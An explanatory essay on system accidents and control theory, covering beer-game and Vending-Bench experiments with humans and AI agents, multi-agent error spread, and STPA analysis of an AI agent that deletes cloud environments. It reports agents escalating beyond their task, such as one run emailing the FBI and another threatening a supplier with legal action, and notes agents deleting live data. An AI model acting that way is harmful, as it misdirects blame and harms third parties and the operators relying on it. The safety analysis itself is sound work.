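| Usable | 3.8 to 4.0 | 4.3 to 4.7 |

Complexity reduced predictability much more than it reduced observability. In Leveson's terms, the volunteers could still see the current state of the lights but were less sure how that state would change. If this holds in larger systems, better displays would solve only part of an operator's problem. However, the volunteers only gave opinions, and the experiment didn't test whether they could predict what the lights would do. No accident was possible, and none of the three features concerned coupling. Sammarco also warns that his measures may not carry over to other systems.

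### Could any record refute Perrow?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think that no evidence could disprove the theory. A system that has had no normal accident may still have one later, and an analyst can make an accident count as normal or not by changing where they draw the system's boundary. They still recommend teaching the theory because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it accepts it.

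The first reason applies to the claim that an accident will happen eventually, which no finite record can contradict. It does not apply to the claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have system accidents more often than others, which Wolf's results could have contradicted. This second claim is the one that matters to anyone choosing between two designs.

The boundary problem is harder to avoid. The Black Hawk accident looks like an interaction of several small failures if the system is the whole operation over northern Iraq, but like a simple error by two pilots who misidentified their target if the system is the pair of F-15s. Air traffic control alone can count as loosely coupled, while the air transport system that contains it counts as tightly coupled. Researchers can deal with this by fixing the boundaries before they see the accident records. One group could rate the complexity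 and coupling of each system, and a second group, without knowing the ratings, could decide which accidents involved unexpected interactions.

Such a test would need a great many systems because system accidents are rare. If a refinery has one chance in 1,000 of a system accident each year, the chance that 70 refineries will have none in five years is 0.999 to the power of 350, or about 70 per cent. Wolf therefore had to count ordinary releases, which happen often enough to analyse but may have different causes. At the same rate, the 15,145 plants in the first round of the chemical database would have about 76 system accidents in five years, which might be enough. However, the plants reported their chemicals, employees and accidents, but not how their pipes were connected or how much slack they had.

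## Experiments with people and AI agents running simulated systems

System accidents are so rare that few researchers can compare how often they happen at real plants. In a simulation, researchers can run the same system dozens of times, change one feature while keeping the rest the same, and know exactly what each person or program could see. The losses in these experiments are money or fish rather than lives, so the results are of little use for estimating how often refineries explode. They do show how well a controller copes when effects arrive late and other controllers are acting on the same process.

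### Four people and a supply of beer

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in *Management Science* in 1989) analyses the beer distribution game, which MIT had used in teaching for nearly thirty years by 1987. Four people run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, each with a stock of beer. Every week each player fills the order from the stage below and decides how many cases to order from the stage above, while the factory orders its own production. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

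Each stage starts with 12 cases and a steady flow of four a week. In week 5 customer demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there until the end. This is the only outside change to the system.

Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. These had 44 players, both students and business executives. The teams that did worst also tended to make more mistakes in their records, so the sample makes the players look slightly better than they were. Because he could not calculate perfect play, he searched by computer for the best version of a simple ordering rule that used only the information a player had. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of the rule.

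The teams failed in similar ways. Customers had raised their orders by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by 28 on average, to a peak of 32, about fifteen weeks after the change. By then the stages had run out of beer and owed cases to one another. When the beer they had ordered arrived, it piled up, and they cut their orders sharply. The swings in orders grew from one stage to the next, which managers call the bullwhip effect.

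Sterman found that a short formula described most players well. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in orders on average:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order).

Here α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order (the pipeline) that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, so on average the players failed to account for about two thirds of the beer on its way to them when they placed new orders.

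Suppose a player is 30 cases short, replaces every case sold, and tries to make up 65 per cent of the shortfall each week. Nothing arrives for three weeks. If the player counts the whole pipeline, the extra orders over those weeks come to about 29 cases, close to the 30 needed. If the player counts only 34 per cent of the pipeline (a β of 0.34), they come to about 47, and if the player ignores it, nearly 60. Sterman compares this with a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, because the first has not yet come.

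One factory player ignored the pipeline and raised production orders to 50 cases a week when the distributor was asking for 20. Another counted the whole pipeline and raised orders by less than the distributor had, which made the supply chain more stable.

### Why the players misread the system

Leveson's analyses often trace accidents to information that never reached the controller, such as the position of the valve at Three Mile Island. Players in the beer game had the information they needed, since they wrote down their own orders every week and could have subtracted what had arrived to find what was still on order. Their process models were wrong about how the process changes, because they did not allow enough for actions that had begun but had not yet taken effect. Sterman calls this a misperception of feedback, and a better display would not necessarily have corrected it.

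The players also misjudged the cause of the trouble. After the game Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. Many were shocked to learn that demand had been flat after one small rise. They had created the wave themselves, but they blamed the customers, and many thought better forecasts would help. Even with a perfect forecast, a player who ignored the pipeline would still have ordered too much.

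The players' inconsistency added little to their costs. When Sterman replaced each player with the formula fitted to that player's orders, which applied the same rule every week, costs fell by about 5 per cent.

Uncertainty about customer demand does not explain the swings either. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how demand was distributed and removed the usual operational causes, and the bullwhip still appeared. Fu and Gonzalez disputed the idea that people lack the mental ability to handle such systems, and found in two experiments that beer game players did significantly better with repeated practice. Sterman's players had only one game, so his results describe beginners at that task, even though some were senior executives. Refinery operators get plenty of practice at routine operation but very little at handling accidents.

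Sterman doubted that real managers forget goods on order. He thought the mistake was more likely across a whole market, where each firm knows its own pipeline but not its competitors'. If ten property companies each respond to a shortage of offices by starting a building, they may together build too many, even if each counted its own pipeline correctly.

### Managers without rivals

The beer game leaves open how much of the trouble comes from having four people who cannot talk. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (1996), Erling Moxnes asked each participant to set reindeer quotas alone for a district where earlier herds had eaten most of the lichen. All of them allowed too much grazing. Moxnes attributes this to static mental models, roughly meaning models that left out how the pasture changes over time. A quota that matches the lichen's current growth looks balanced, but it keeps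 the pasture depleted. The manager has to set a lower quota for the lichen to recover.

He followed this with a fishery experiment, described in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998). In it, 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fishing industry, each managed a simulated stock with exclusive rights to it. They ended up with an average of 60 per cent too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. A plausible reason is that a fleet built for the rich early catches is still there when the stock has shrunk. Overfishing is usually explained by rivalry, because nobody leaves fish in the sea for a rival to catch. Rivalry may make overfishing worse at sea, but it can't explain this result, because these managers had no rivals.

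Researchers have also studied delay with a simulated forest fire. The participant plays a fire chief at a command post, learns about fires from a spotter plane, and sends out firefighting units, which report where they are and what they are doing. The chief faces the same three delays as Leveson's controllers, in the order, its effect and the report, but experiences all three as a wait before the result is known. This makes it hard for the chief to tell whether the fire is already out or the units should have left sooner. By the early 1990s researchers had found, with few exceptions, that people did poorly in simulations of this kind, especially when their decisions had delayed or indirect effects. Sometimes they did worse than simple rules of thumb.

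### Agents running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether AI agents could run a very simple business. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep a vending machine. It emailed wholesalers to order goods, waited a few days for delivery, and told a second agent, which stood in for a person at the machine, to fill it, set prices and collect the cash. The score was the agent's final worth in cash and unsold goods. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person, given no more instruction than the models, also played for five hours.

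| Player | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | one run only |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

On average, the best model earned far more than the person, but it sold nothing in one run. Every model, on average, stopped selling before the run ended. There was only one human run, so the experiment cannot show whether people's results vary less, though Backlund and Petersson expect they do.

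Most of the failures began when the agent treated goods as delivered on the date the wholesaler had given as the expected delivery date, and told the second agent to fill the machine. The goods often arrived later that day, so the second agent reported errors. Waiting a few hours or checking the stock again would have solved the problem. The date was only an expectation, just as the light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve. The agent also had a reliable signal, a separate email announcing each actual delivery.

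The agents made the opposite mistake to the beer players, who ordered as though goods on the way did not exist. The agents acted as though those goods had already arrived. Both could have corrected their picture of the pipeline with figures available to them.

The agents' reactions to their first error did much more damage than the error itself. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still being charged, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. A run of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked the stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier daily with threats of legal action, and the notice it gave shrank from 30 days to one second. Like the beer players who blamed their customers, it blamed someone else for a problem caused by its own misreading of the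 situation. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered when the agent noticed that the delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to fill the machine.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because they ran out of memory. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history. But the day an agent stopped selling was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its memory filled up, and in a test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse. The breakdowns usually began with a mistake about the current state of the business, which a longer record of the past does not correct.

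According to *AutoVend* (2026), the newer Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year, and a version called Arena has several agents compete, each with its own machine. Another newer benchmark gives an agent up to four online shops that share a warehouse. The shared warehouse is one of Perrow's common-mode connections. *AutoVend* also notes that the final result alone does little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed. In the original benchmark, for example, the explanation came from reading the messages and could not have come from the scores.

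### Agents in the beer game

The closest comparison between people and agents is *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which gave each of the four positions in the beer game to a language model. Each set-up used the original step in customer demand and was run 30 times for 25 simulated weeks. The paper compared the costs with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech, who had played under the same conditions.

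Earlier models did badly. Teams of GPT-4o mini had costs about twice as high as the students', and some other models broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent, to 33 per cent below the students'. Qwen-3 4B, a small model trained to reason step by step, had costs 77 per cent below the students' without any special preparation.

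| Model in all four positions | Average cost | Costliest of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the task | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

This is a real improvement, but a language model may well have read about the beer game, along with advice to count orders that have not yet arrived. The game has been a teaching exercise for decades, and its standard opening is a rise in customer demand from four cases to eight. The students were not supposed to have had any such preparation.

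The averages also hide a problem. In every run the customers, the instructions and the rules were the same, yet the agents' orders differed from run to run. The retailer's orders differed a little, the wholesaler's more, and the distributor's and factory's most of all. The differences also grew as the weeks passed, because an odd order in one week changes everybody's stock in the next. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. They separate two sources of variation in the orders:

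total variation = variation passed on from customers + variation from the agents' own decisions.

To isolate the second term, they held customer demand at four cases a week throughout. This made the first term zero, but orders still varied more at each stage up the chain.

Long and colleagues tried to reduce noise in the agents' choices by taking the most common of 10 answers for each decision, and then of 100. Neither helped. They found that the models made systematic errors, overreacting to shortages and neglecting goods in the pipeline, so taking more answers only repeated the same mistakes. Sterman had found much the same with people, where removing their inconsistency saved only 5 per cent. This supports the concern that copies of one model are a poor check on one another.

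Giving each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed did reduce costs, by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Like an interlock, the budget stops a panic order whether or not the agent understands the chain. It saved only 3 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, which rarely needed stopping.

More information had uneven effects. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs for all the models, by between 7 and 38 per cent. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped the weak GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Telling agents about stock levels and goods in the pipeline brought little benefit and often made the swings worse. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an agent safe by showing it more of the system. A figure is useful only if the controller understands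 the system well enough to act on it, and these agents, like the human players, had the number but not the right understanding of how it related to the rest of the system.

Long and colleagues therefore trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains, rewarding decisions that led to lower costs over the rest of the game. They trained it on random demand patterns and tested it on the standard step, so it had not simply practised the test. Average cost fell by 40 per cent and the cost of the worst run by more than half. The trained model still saw only its own position when it played, but it had learned from all four. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs, the extreme orders remained. In both versions, the reward for each decision depended on the costs of the position that made it, so the gain probably came from pooling experience from all four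 positions.

That suggests one way around the kind of partial view the ferry captain had at Zeebrugge. A controller may not need to see the whole system during operation if it has learned beforehand how the other positions behave, though this depends on the others behaving as they did in training. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) sets up a harder version of the game, in which some agents react only to their own figures and others try to anticipate the rest of the chain. An agent that reasons carefully about its neighbours can still order the wrong amount if it expects them to reason carefully too.

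### How far errors spread between agents

The structure of a supply chain is given, but a company that uses several agents on one job has to choose how to arrange them. The arrangement determines whether anyone checks a mistake before it does harm. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents.

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
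- Centralised agents work for a coordinating agent, which divides up the task and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised agents discuss the task with one another in rounds.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator and also exchange messages directly.

The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work and repairing software. The researchers tested nine models from three companies, all from 2025 or earlier, and gave each arrangement the same total computing budget. The table shows averages over all the tasks.

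| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the working record | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 515% |

Kim and colleagues estimate the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 from the text the agents produced while working. They measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often agents failed at tasks. Independent agents failed at 63.0 per cent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53.4 per cent. Centralised teams failed about as often as the single agent. Once the researchers allowed for other features of each arrangement, such as its efficiency, the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance by itself.

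"Spread" is also a misleading word for the independent agents. They never exchanged messages, so no error passed between them. Their mistakes went straight into the final result because nobody compared the answers. This is closer to a set of component failures with no inspector than to one of Perrow's system accidents.

Independent agents left out something already established, such as an earlier fact about the task, in 24.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for agents with a coordinator. But coordination also caused new failures, in which agents misread messages or lost track of who was doing what. These failures were impossible for independent agents, and their rate was 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in the hybrid teams with the most connections. This is a small-scale example of Perrow's objection to redundancy, since each channel added to catch mistakes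 could itself fail.

The best arrangement depends on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings and news separately, centralised teams did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, every team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could see both, and used up its budget on messages about them.

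Kim and colleagues concluded that teams beyond three or four agents would have too little computation left for each agent's reasoning. A later design avoids much of the coordination overhead. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents put their findings in a shared store and build on what is there, without a coordinator assigning jobs. On one of the same benchmarks, web research, performance with a small model was still rising when the group reached 128 agents. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4 per cent with or without an added agent that failed at every step, because none of them waited for its contribution.

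In Perrow's terms, that group is loosely coupled, and it behaves as he would predict. The test was gentle, however, because the broken agent returned error messages and published nothing, so the others had nothing false to build on. An agent that put a plausible but wrong finding into the shared store would be a much harder case, because the finding would reach every other agent. Similarly, the crew of the radar aircraft over Iraq shared a display with commanders on the ground, and when the crew removed the letter H from it, the commanders lost track of the helicopters too.

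These experiments provide little evidence about Perrow's dilemma over central and local authority, because the agents had no emergency to deal with and a wrong answer in one task did not damage the next. Centralised checking takes time, since the coordinator has to wait for results and read them. In research on company finances that delay only slows the work, but in a plant where trouble spreads in seconds it could use up the time available to act.

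### Where people and agents differ

People and AI agents share some difficulties. Their actions have delayed effects, something is always in transit, and other controllers are changing the same system. Both groups tend to act on the state they can see, and some people and agents blame an outsider when the result is not what they expected.

The models differ from people in how quickly their results change and in how unevenly they fail. In the beer game, agents went from costing twice as much as students to costing much less than them in one generation of models. Business experience seems to help people much less, since Long and colleagues cite research in which managers and students got comparable results, although Fu and Gonzalez's players did improve by practising the game itself. But a person would probably not have written to the FBI about a missing delivery, as one agent did. For a company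 choosing between people and models, the worst run matters as well as the average, and in the beer game GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average.

Thirty runs are also too few to reliably reveal a disaster that happens once in 100 games, just as 30 near misses reveal little about a safeguard that rarely fails. Researchers can fix this by running the simulated supply chain thousands of times, which costs less than doing the same with a refinery.

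### Simulations with a known answer

Running a simulation more often does not reveal a connection that is missing from it. If a programmer had modeled the compartments of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* as separate, an agent could have become an expert on the simulated ship without learning that oil could reach the engines on the real one.

Simulations can still surprise the people who build or play them. Backlund and Petersson found the confusion over delivery dates by reading what the agents had done, and the bullwhip effect has surprised players for decades. Both surprises followed from rules that somebody had written down. A simulation can reveal unforeseen consequences of known connections. Some of Perrow's accidents involved such consequences, including the part of Three Mile Island that depended on the well-understood behaviour of steam and water.

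Scoring also limits these experiments. In benchmarks such as ITBench and OpenRCA, agents look for the cause of a fault in a software system, which is close to the work an operator does in an accident. Whoever marks the answers must already know the cause. Such a test can measure whether an agent searches large records well, resists an early wrong guess, and tells a cause from its symptoms, all of which the operators at Three Mile Island needed to do, but not whether it would find a cause that the markers had ruled out. If Shell's engineers had written a test about the Moerdijk reactors before the explosion there, they would have assumed that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst and marked down an agent that correctly suspected it did.

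Designers can test whether an agent notices that its model no longer fits the system. One team would build the agent, and another would change the simulation without telling the first. In the beer game, two stages might begin to share one lorry, so that a large order from the retailer held up the distributor's beer. Unlike the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem, this agent would not be told of the change and would have to infer it from deliveries that no longer matched its orders. A good agent would slow down, check, or ask somebody. The agents in Vending-Bench met a mild case of this when the second agent reported that the goods were not there, and most of the runs that went wrong did so because the agent explained the contradiction away. The second team would still have to think of the changes, so passing the test would show only that an agent can recognise the kinds of surprise that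 the team had thought to prepare.

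## Hazard analysis and the model an AI agent would need

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is one of the systematic methods engineers use to anticipate surprises. It is a hazard analysis based on Leveson's argument that accidents come from inadequate control. In the four steps of its handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), analysts decide which losses to prevent and which hazards lead to them, draw the control structure, list unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one. As they work, they record what each controller needs to know, so the method can also show what an AI agent's process model should contain.

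An imaginary software company runs its programs in cloud environments, which are sets of rented servers, databases and settings in another firm's data centre. Customers use the live environments, and programmers test changes in copies. The company lets an AI agent delete and rebuild environments, because old copies cost money and a fresh one often fixes a fault. The analysis below only illustrates the method, but AI agents have deleted live data at real companies.

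### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of private information or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Analysts then negate each hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the plant must not release radioactive material.

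| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot use the service | An environment that people or programs depend on is unavailable | Environments in use must stay available |
| The company loses data for good | Needed data has no recoverable copy | Needed data must always have a recoverable copy |
| Outsiders obtain private data | Private data sits in an environment that nobody is securing | Somebody must secure every environment that holds private data |

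The agent does not appear in this table because Leveson and Thomas would class "the agent deletes the wrong environment" as a cause rather than a hazard. They keep causes out of this step because an analyst who starts with one may overlook others, such as a colleague who deletes the same environment by hand. A hazard can last a long time without a loss. The company might have no recoverable copy of its data for a year and find out only when a disk fails.

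### The control structure

The analysts then draw a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands run down and feedback runs up. In the example, an engineer gives the agent tasks and permissions, the agent sends commands to the cloud platform (the provider's software for creating and removing environments), and the platform carries them out. A release manager can declare a freeze, a period, such as a holiday sale, when nobody may change the live systems. Other engineers and a backup program act on the same environments.

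The diagram records which channels exist, without assuming that anyone will use them properly. According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing it is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that can give a command but lacks the feedback to tell when the command is safe. Suppose the release manager announces freezes in the staff chat, which the agent cannot read. The diagram then has no line from the manager to the agent, which shows that news of a freeze cannot reach the agent's process model.

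To find missing feedback lines, analysts start with a controller's responsibilities, work out what its process model must include to meet them, and then identify the feedback that the model requires. In the handbook's main example, a computer has to pulse an aircraft's brakes during a skid, so its model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, which the wheel speeds can show. The cloud agent has to remove environments that nobody needs, so its model must include whether anyone needs a given environment, which no single reading can establish.

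### Four ways to delete unsafely

In the third step, the analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. This can happen when the controller withholds the action, gives it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies these cases to the command "delete".

| Way | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent leaves a test copy of customer records online after the tests end | Nobody is securing private data |
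| Given | The agent deletes an environment that customers are using | Environment unavailable |
| Given | The agent deletes an environment that another team or program is using | Environment unavailable |
| Given | The agent deletes part of the live system during a freeze | Environment unavailable |
| Given | The agent deletes an environment that contains the only backups of its data | No recoverable copy |
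| Mistimed | The agent deletes the old environment before its replacement can take over | Environment unavailable |
| Stopped too soon | The agent removes the servers but leaves a database that nobody looks after | Nobody is securing private data |
| Continued too long | The agent works down a list and goes on past the environments it should remove | Environment unavailable |

Leveson and Thomas write that the four categories are provably complete. That is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, start at the wrong time or end at the wrong time. The last category applies only to actions that take time, and it applies here because removing an environment with dozens of parts usually takes minutes.

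People easily forget that withholding a command can be hazardous. A company worried about its agent might forbid it to delete anything, and customer records that should be deleted would then stay online until somebody else remembered to delete them.

Each entry needs a context, because "the agent deletes an environment" is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The context must be the true state of the world. An entry such as "the agent deletes an environment that it has wrongly classed as a test copy" mixes the unsafe action with its cause, which belongs in the fourth step. This rule makes the table useful for designing the agent because, unless something else prevents the unsafe action, the agent can reliably avoid it only by knowing the context.

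### What the agent's model must hold

The contexts reduce to five variables.

| Variable | Why the agent needs it | Feedback that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this environment live? | Customers may be using it, or its replacement may not be ready | Current traffic, and the settings that direct customers to an environment |
| Who else uses or changes it? | Another team, program or agent may depend on it | Access records, and a register in which people reserve environments |
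| Is a freeze in force? | The release manager may have forbidden changes | A setting that the manager controls and the agent can read |
| Do backups survive the deletion? | The platform may remove them along with the environment | Where the backups are, the platform's deletion rules, and a recent trial recovery |
| How old is this information? | Any of the other answers may have changed | A time on every reading, and new readings just before and during the deletion |

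In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Many of them describe misleading feedback. For example, an environment might be named "test-2" even though a programmer directed customers to it on Friday while repairing the usual one. An agent that relied on the name would delete a live environment.

A Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012 had a similar fault. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when the aircraft was on the ground, which it detected partly through switches that registered weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not register the weight, and the software blocked reverse thrust. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment. The designers had chosen the right variable, whether the aircraft was on the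 ground, but the feedback did not always match its true value.

Access records can mislead because thirty days of them may not include a program that runs once a quarter. The danger with the freeze is that the agent treats silence as permission, much as the F-15 pilots over Iraq did. The agent's model needs three values, "freeze", "no freeze" and "unknown", and the agent should ask when the value is "unknown".

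An agent that asks whether backups exist may correctly learn that they do, then delete them along with the environment. It needs to know whether the backups would survive the deletion. In Leveson's terms, this concerns how the process can change rather than its current state, so the agent has to know the platform's rules as well as its present contents.

The age of the agent's information affects all the other answers. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each day that somebody starts using an idle environment. If the agent checked a minute ago, the chance that somebody has started since is about 1 in 70,000. After three days it is about 6 per cent, and after a week about 13 per cent. A safety measure can cause such delays, as when the agent checks an environment, asks an engineer for permission to delete it, and gets the answer three days later. If the agent then deletes the environment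 without checking again, it is relying on an approval based on old information.

Other loss scenarios begin with a safe command that the process does not carry out. The agent may notice a warning and cancel the deletion after the platform has started it. If the agent assumes that the cancellation worked, it will report that a half-deleted environment is intact. To avoid this, it has to check what remains.

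Analysts use these scenarios to change the design, for example by adding an interlock that makes the platform refuse deletions during a freeze. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action in the analysis even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. Keeping deleted environments for thirty days protects their data, but customers still lose the service until someone restores the environment. The agent therefore still needs to know whether an environment is live.

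### Does STPA find more than older methods?

With older methods, engineers mostly look for ways that parts can fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects upwards. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. With either method, they could easily miss a deletion that the platform carries out correctly on a live environment, because no part has broken. However, a careful analyst could still list "chooses the wrong environment" as a failure of the agent.

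Leveson and Thomas claim, without giving numbers, that in every comparison analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, in much less time. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises several of these comparisons. Ishimatsu and colleagues used STPA on an unmanned spacecraft that carries supplies to the International Space Station, and reported finding every cause in the existing fault trees, plus others involving software and the design of the whole system. Fleming and colleagues examined a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped to develop STPA ran the earlier comparisons. They may have been unusually skilled at it, and they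 had an interest in the result.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared the three methods using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom knew little about safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system or an aircraft collision warning system, and wrote a list of safety requirements for the software.

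| Average of three groups | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA led on both counts of requirements, and its lead in the number of requirements was statistically significant, but it was also the slowest method. With STPA, the students wrote about 36 per cent more requirements than with FMEA but took 23 per cent longer, so they wrote only about 10 per cent more per minute. The sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. The result does not support the claim that STPA is much cheaper, at least for beginners.

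The shares in the first row add up to 100 per cent, which would happen if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement again whenever a second method produced it, or if no two methods produced the same one. In either case, the figure for STPA is its share of everything the students wrote down, not the share of real dangers that they found, since nobody knew how many real dangers there were.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA using the same documents. They estimated that both analyses took about the same time. The two analyses found 30 hazards in all, of which 13 were on both lists, nine only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list.

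Sulaman and colleagues call these results similar. The partial overlap suggests that the methods are also complementary, since an engineer using only one would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards. It contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. But with one analyst per method, some of the difference may come from the analysts.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Here, 13 of the 22 hazards in the STPA list, or 59 per cent, were already in the FMEA list. If the FMEA analyst's 21 hazards were 59 per cent of the total, there were about 35 or 36 hazards, and five or six were on neither list. This estimate assumes that the analyses were independent and that every hazard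 was equally easy to find. But both analysts worked from the same description of the car and were unlikely to find a hazard it left out, so the true number missed is probably higher.

FMEA has an advantage over STPA because it gives analysts a number for ranking hazards. They score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. In the car study, a fault in switching from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while an attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. These scores depend on guesses, which can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to release gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. STPA analysts avoid guessing probabilities by ranking hazards according to the losses they could cause, but this ranking does not distinguish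 likely hazards from unlikely ones.

### The growth of the analysis

An STPA can become very long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with 5 components and 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in all four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions. Each of these can arise through four kinds of loss scenario, which makes 320 scenarios. An engineer who spent 15 minutes on each scenario would need 80 hours, or two working weeks.

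These figures come from multiplication, not from a finished analysis. By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' arithmetic, the totals grow in proportion to the number of control actions, not exponentially as they warn, so 40 actions would give 160 unsafe control actions and 640 scenarios. Real totals can be higher or lower, because an action may be unsafe in several contexts under one type of unsafe control action and in none under another. For the cloud agent, giving the "delete" command already has four entries.

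The multiplication also assumes that someone can list the control actions. A brake computer has a fixed set of commands, but an agent that can type any instruction into a computer can make an environment unavailable by deleting it, cancelling the account that pays for it, or running a program it has just written. Analysts can group such actions by their effect, much as Leveson and Thomas begin with "climb" rather than each lever in a cockpit. The company can also give the agent a short list of permitted commands, which limits what it can do but makes it much easier to analyse.

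### STPA and systems with language models

Several recent papers apply STPA to systems that contain language models or use such models to do the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) does both, using a language model to help analyse a simple assistant that recommends walking trails. The analysis listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, from users to local businesses, along with 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Hong and colleagues merged the hazards into 50, but Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten. Listing the hazards cost less than two dollars and turned up some that Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have anticipated, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions.

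They then designed controls for three of the 50 hazards and analysed a single control action, in which data scientists change the language model or its instructions. Even this exposed a flaw in their design, because they had added a display for monitoring the system but nothing ensured that anyone would look at it regularly. The language model made the early lists easier to produce, but people still had to choose what to pursue, and a serious hazard could easily be among the 47 they left aside.

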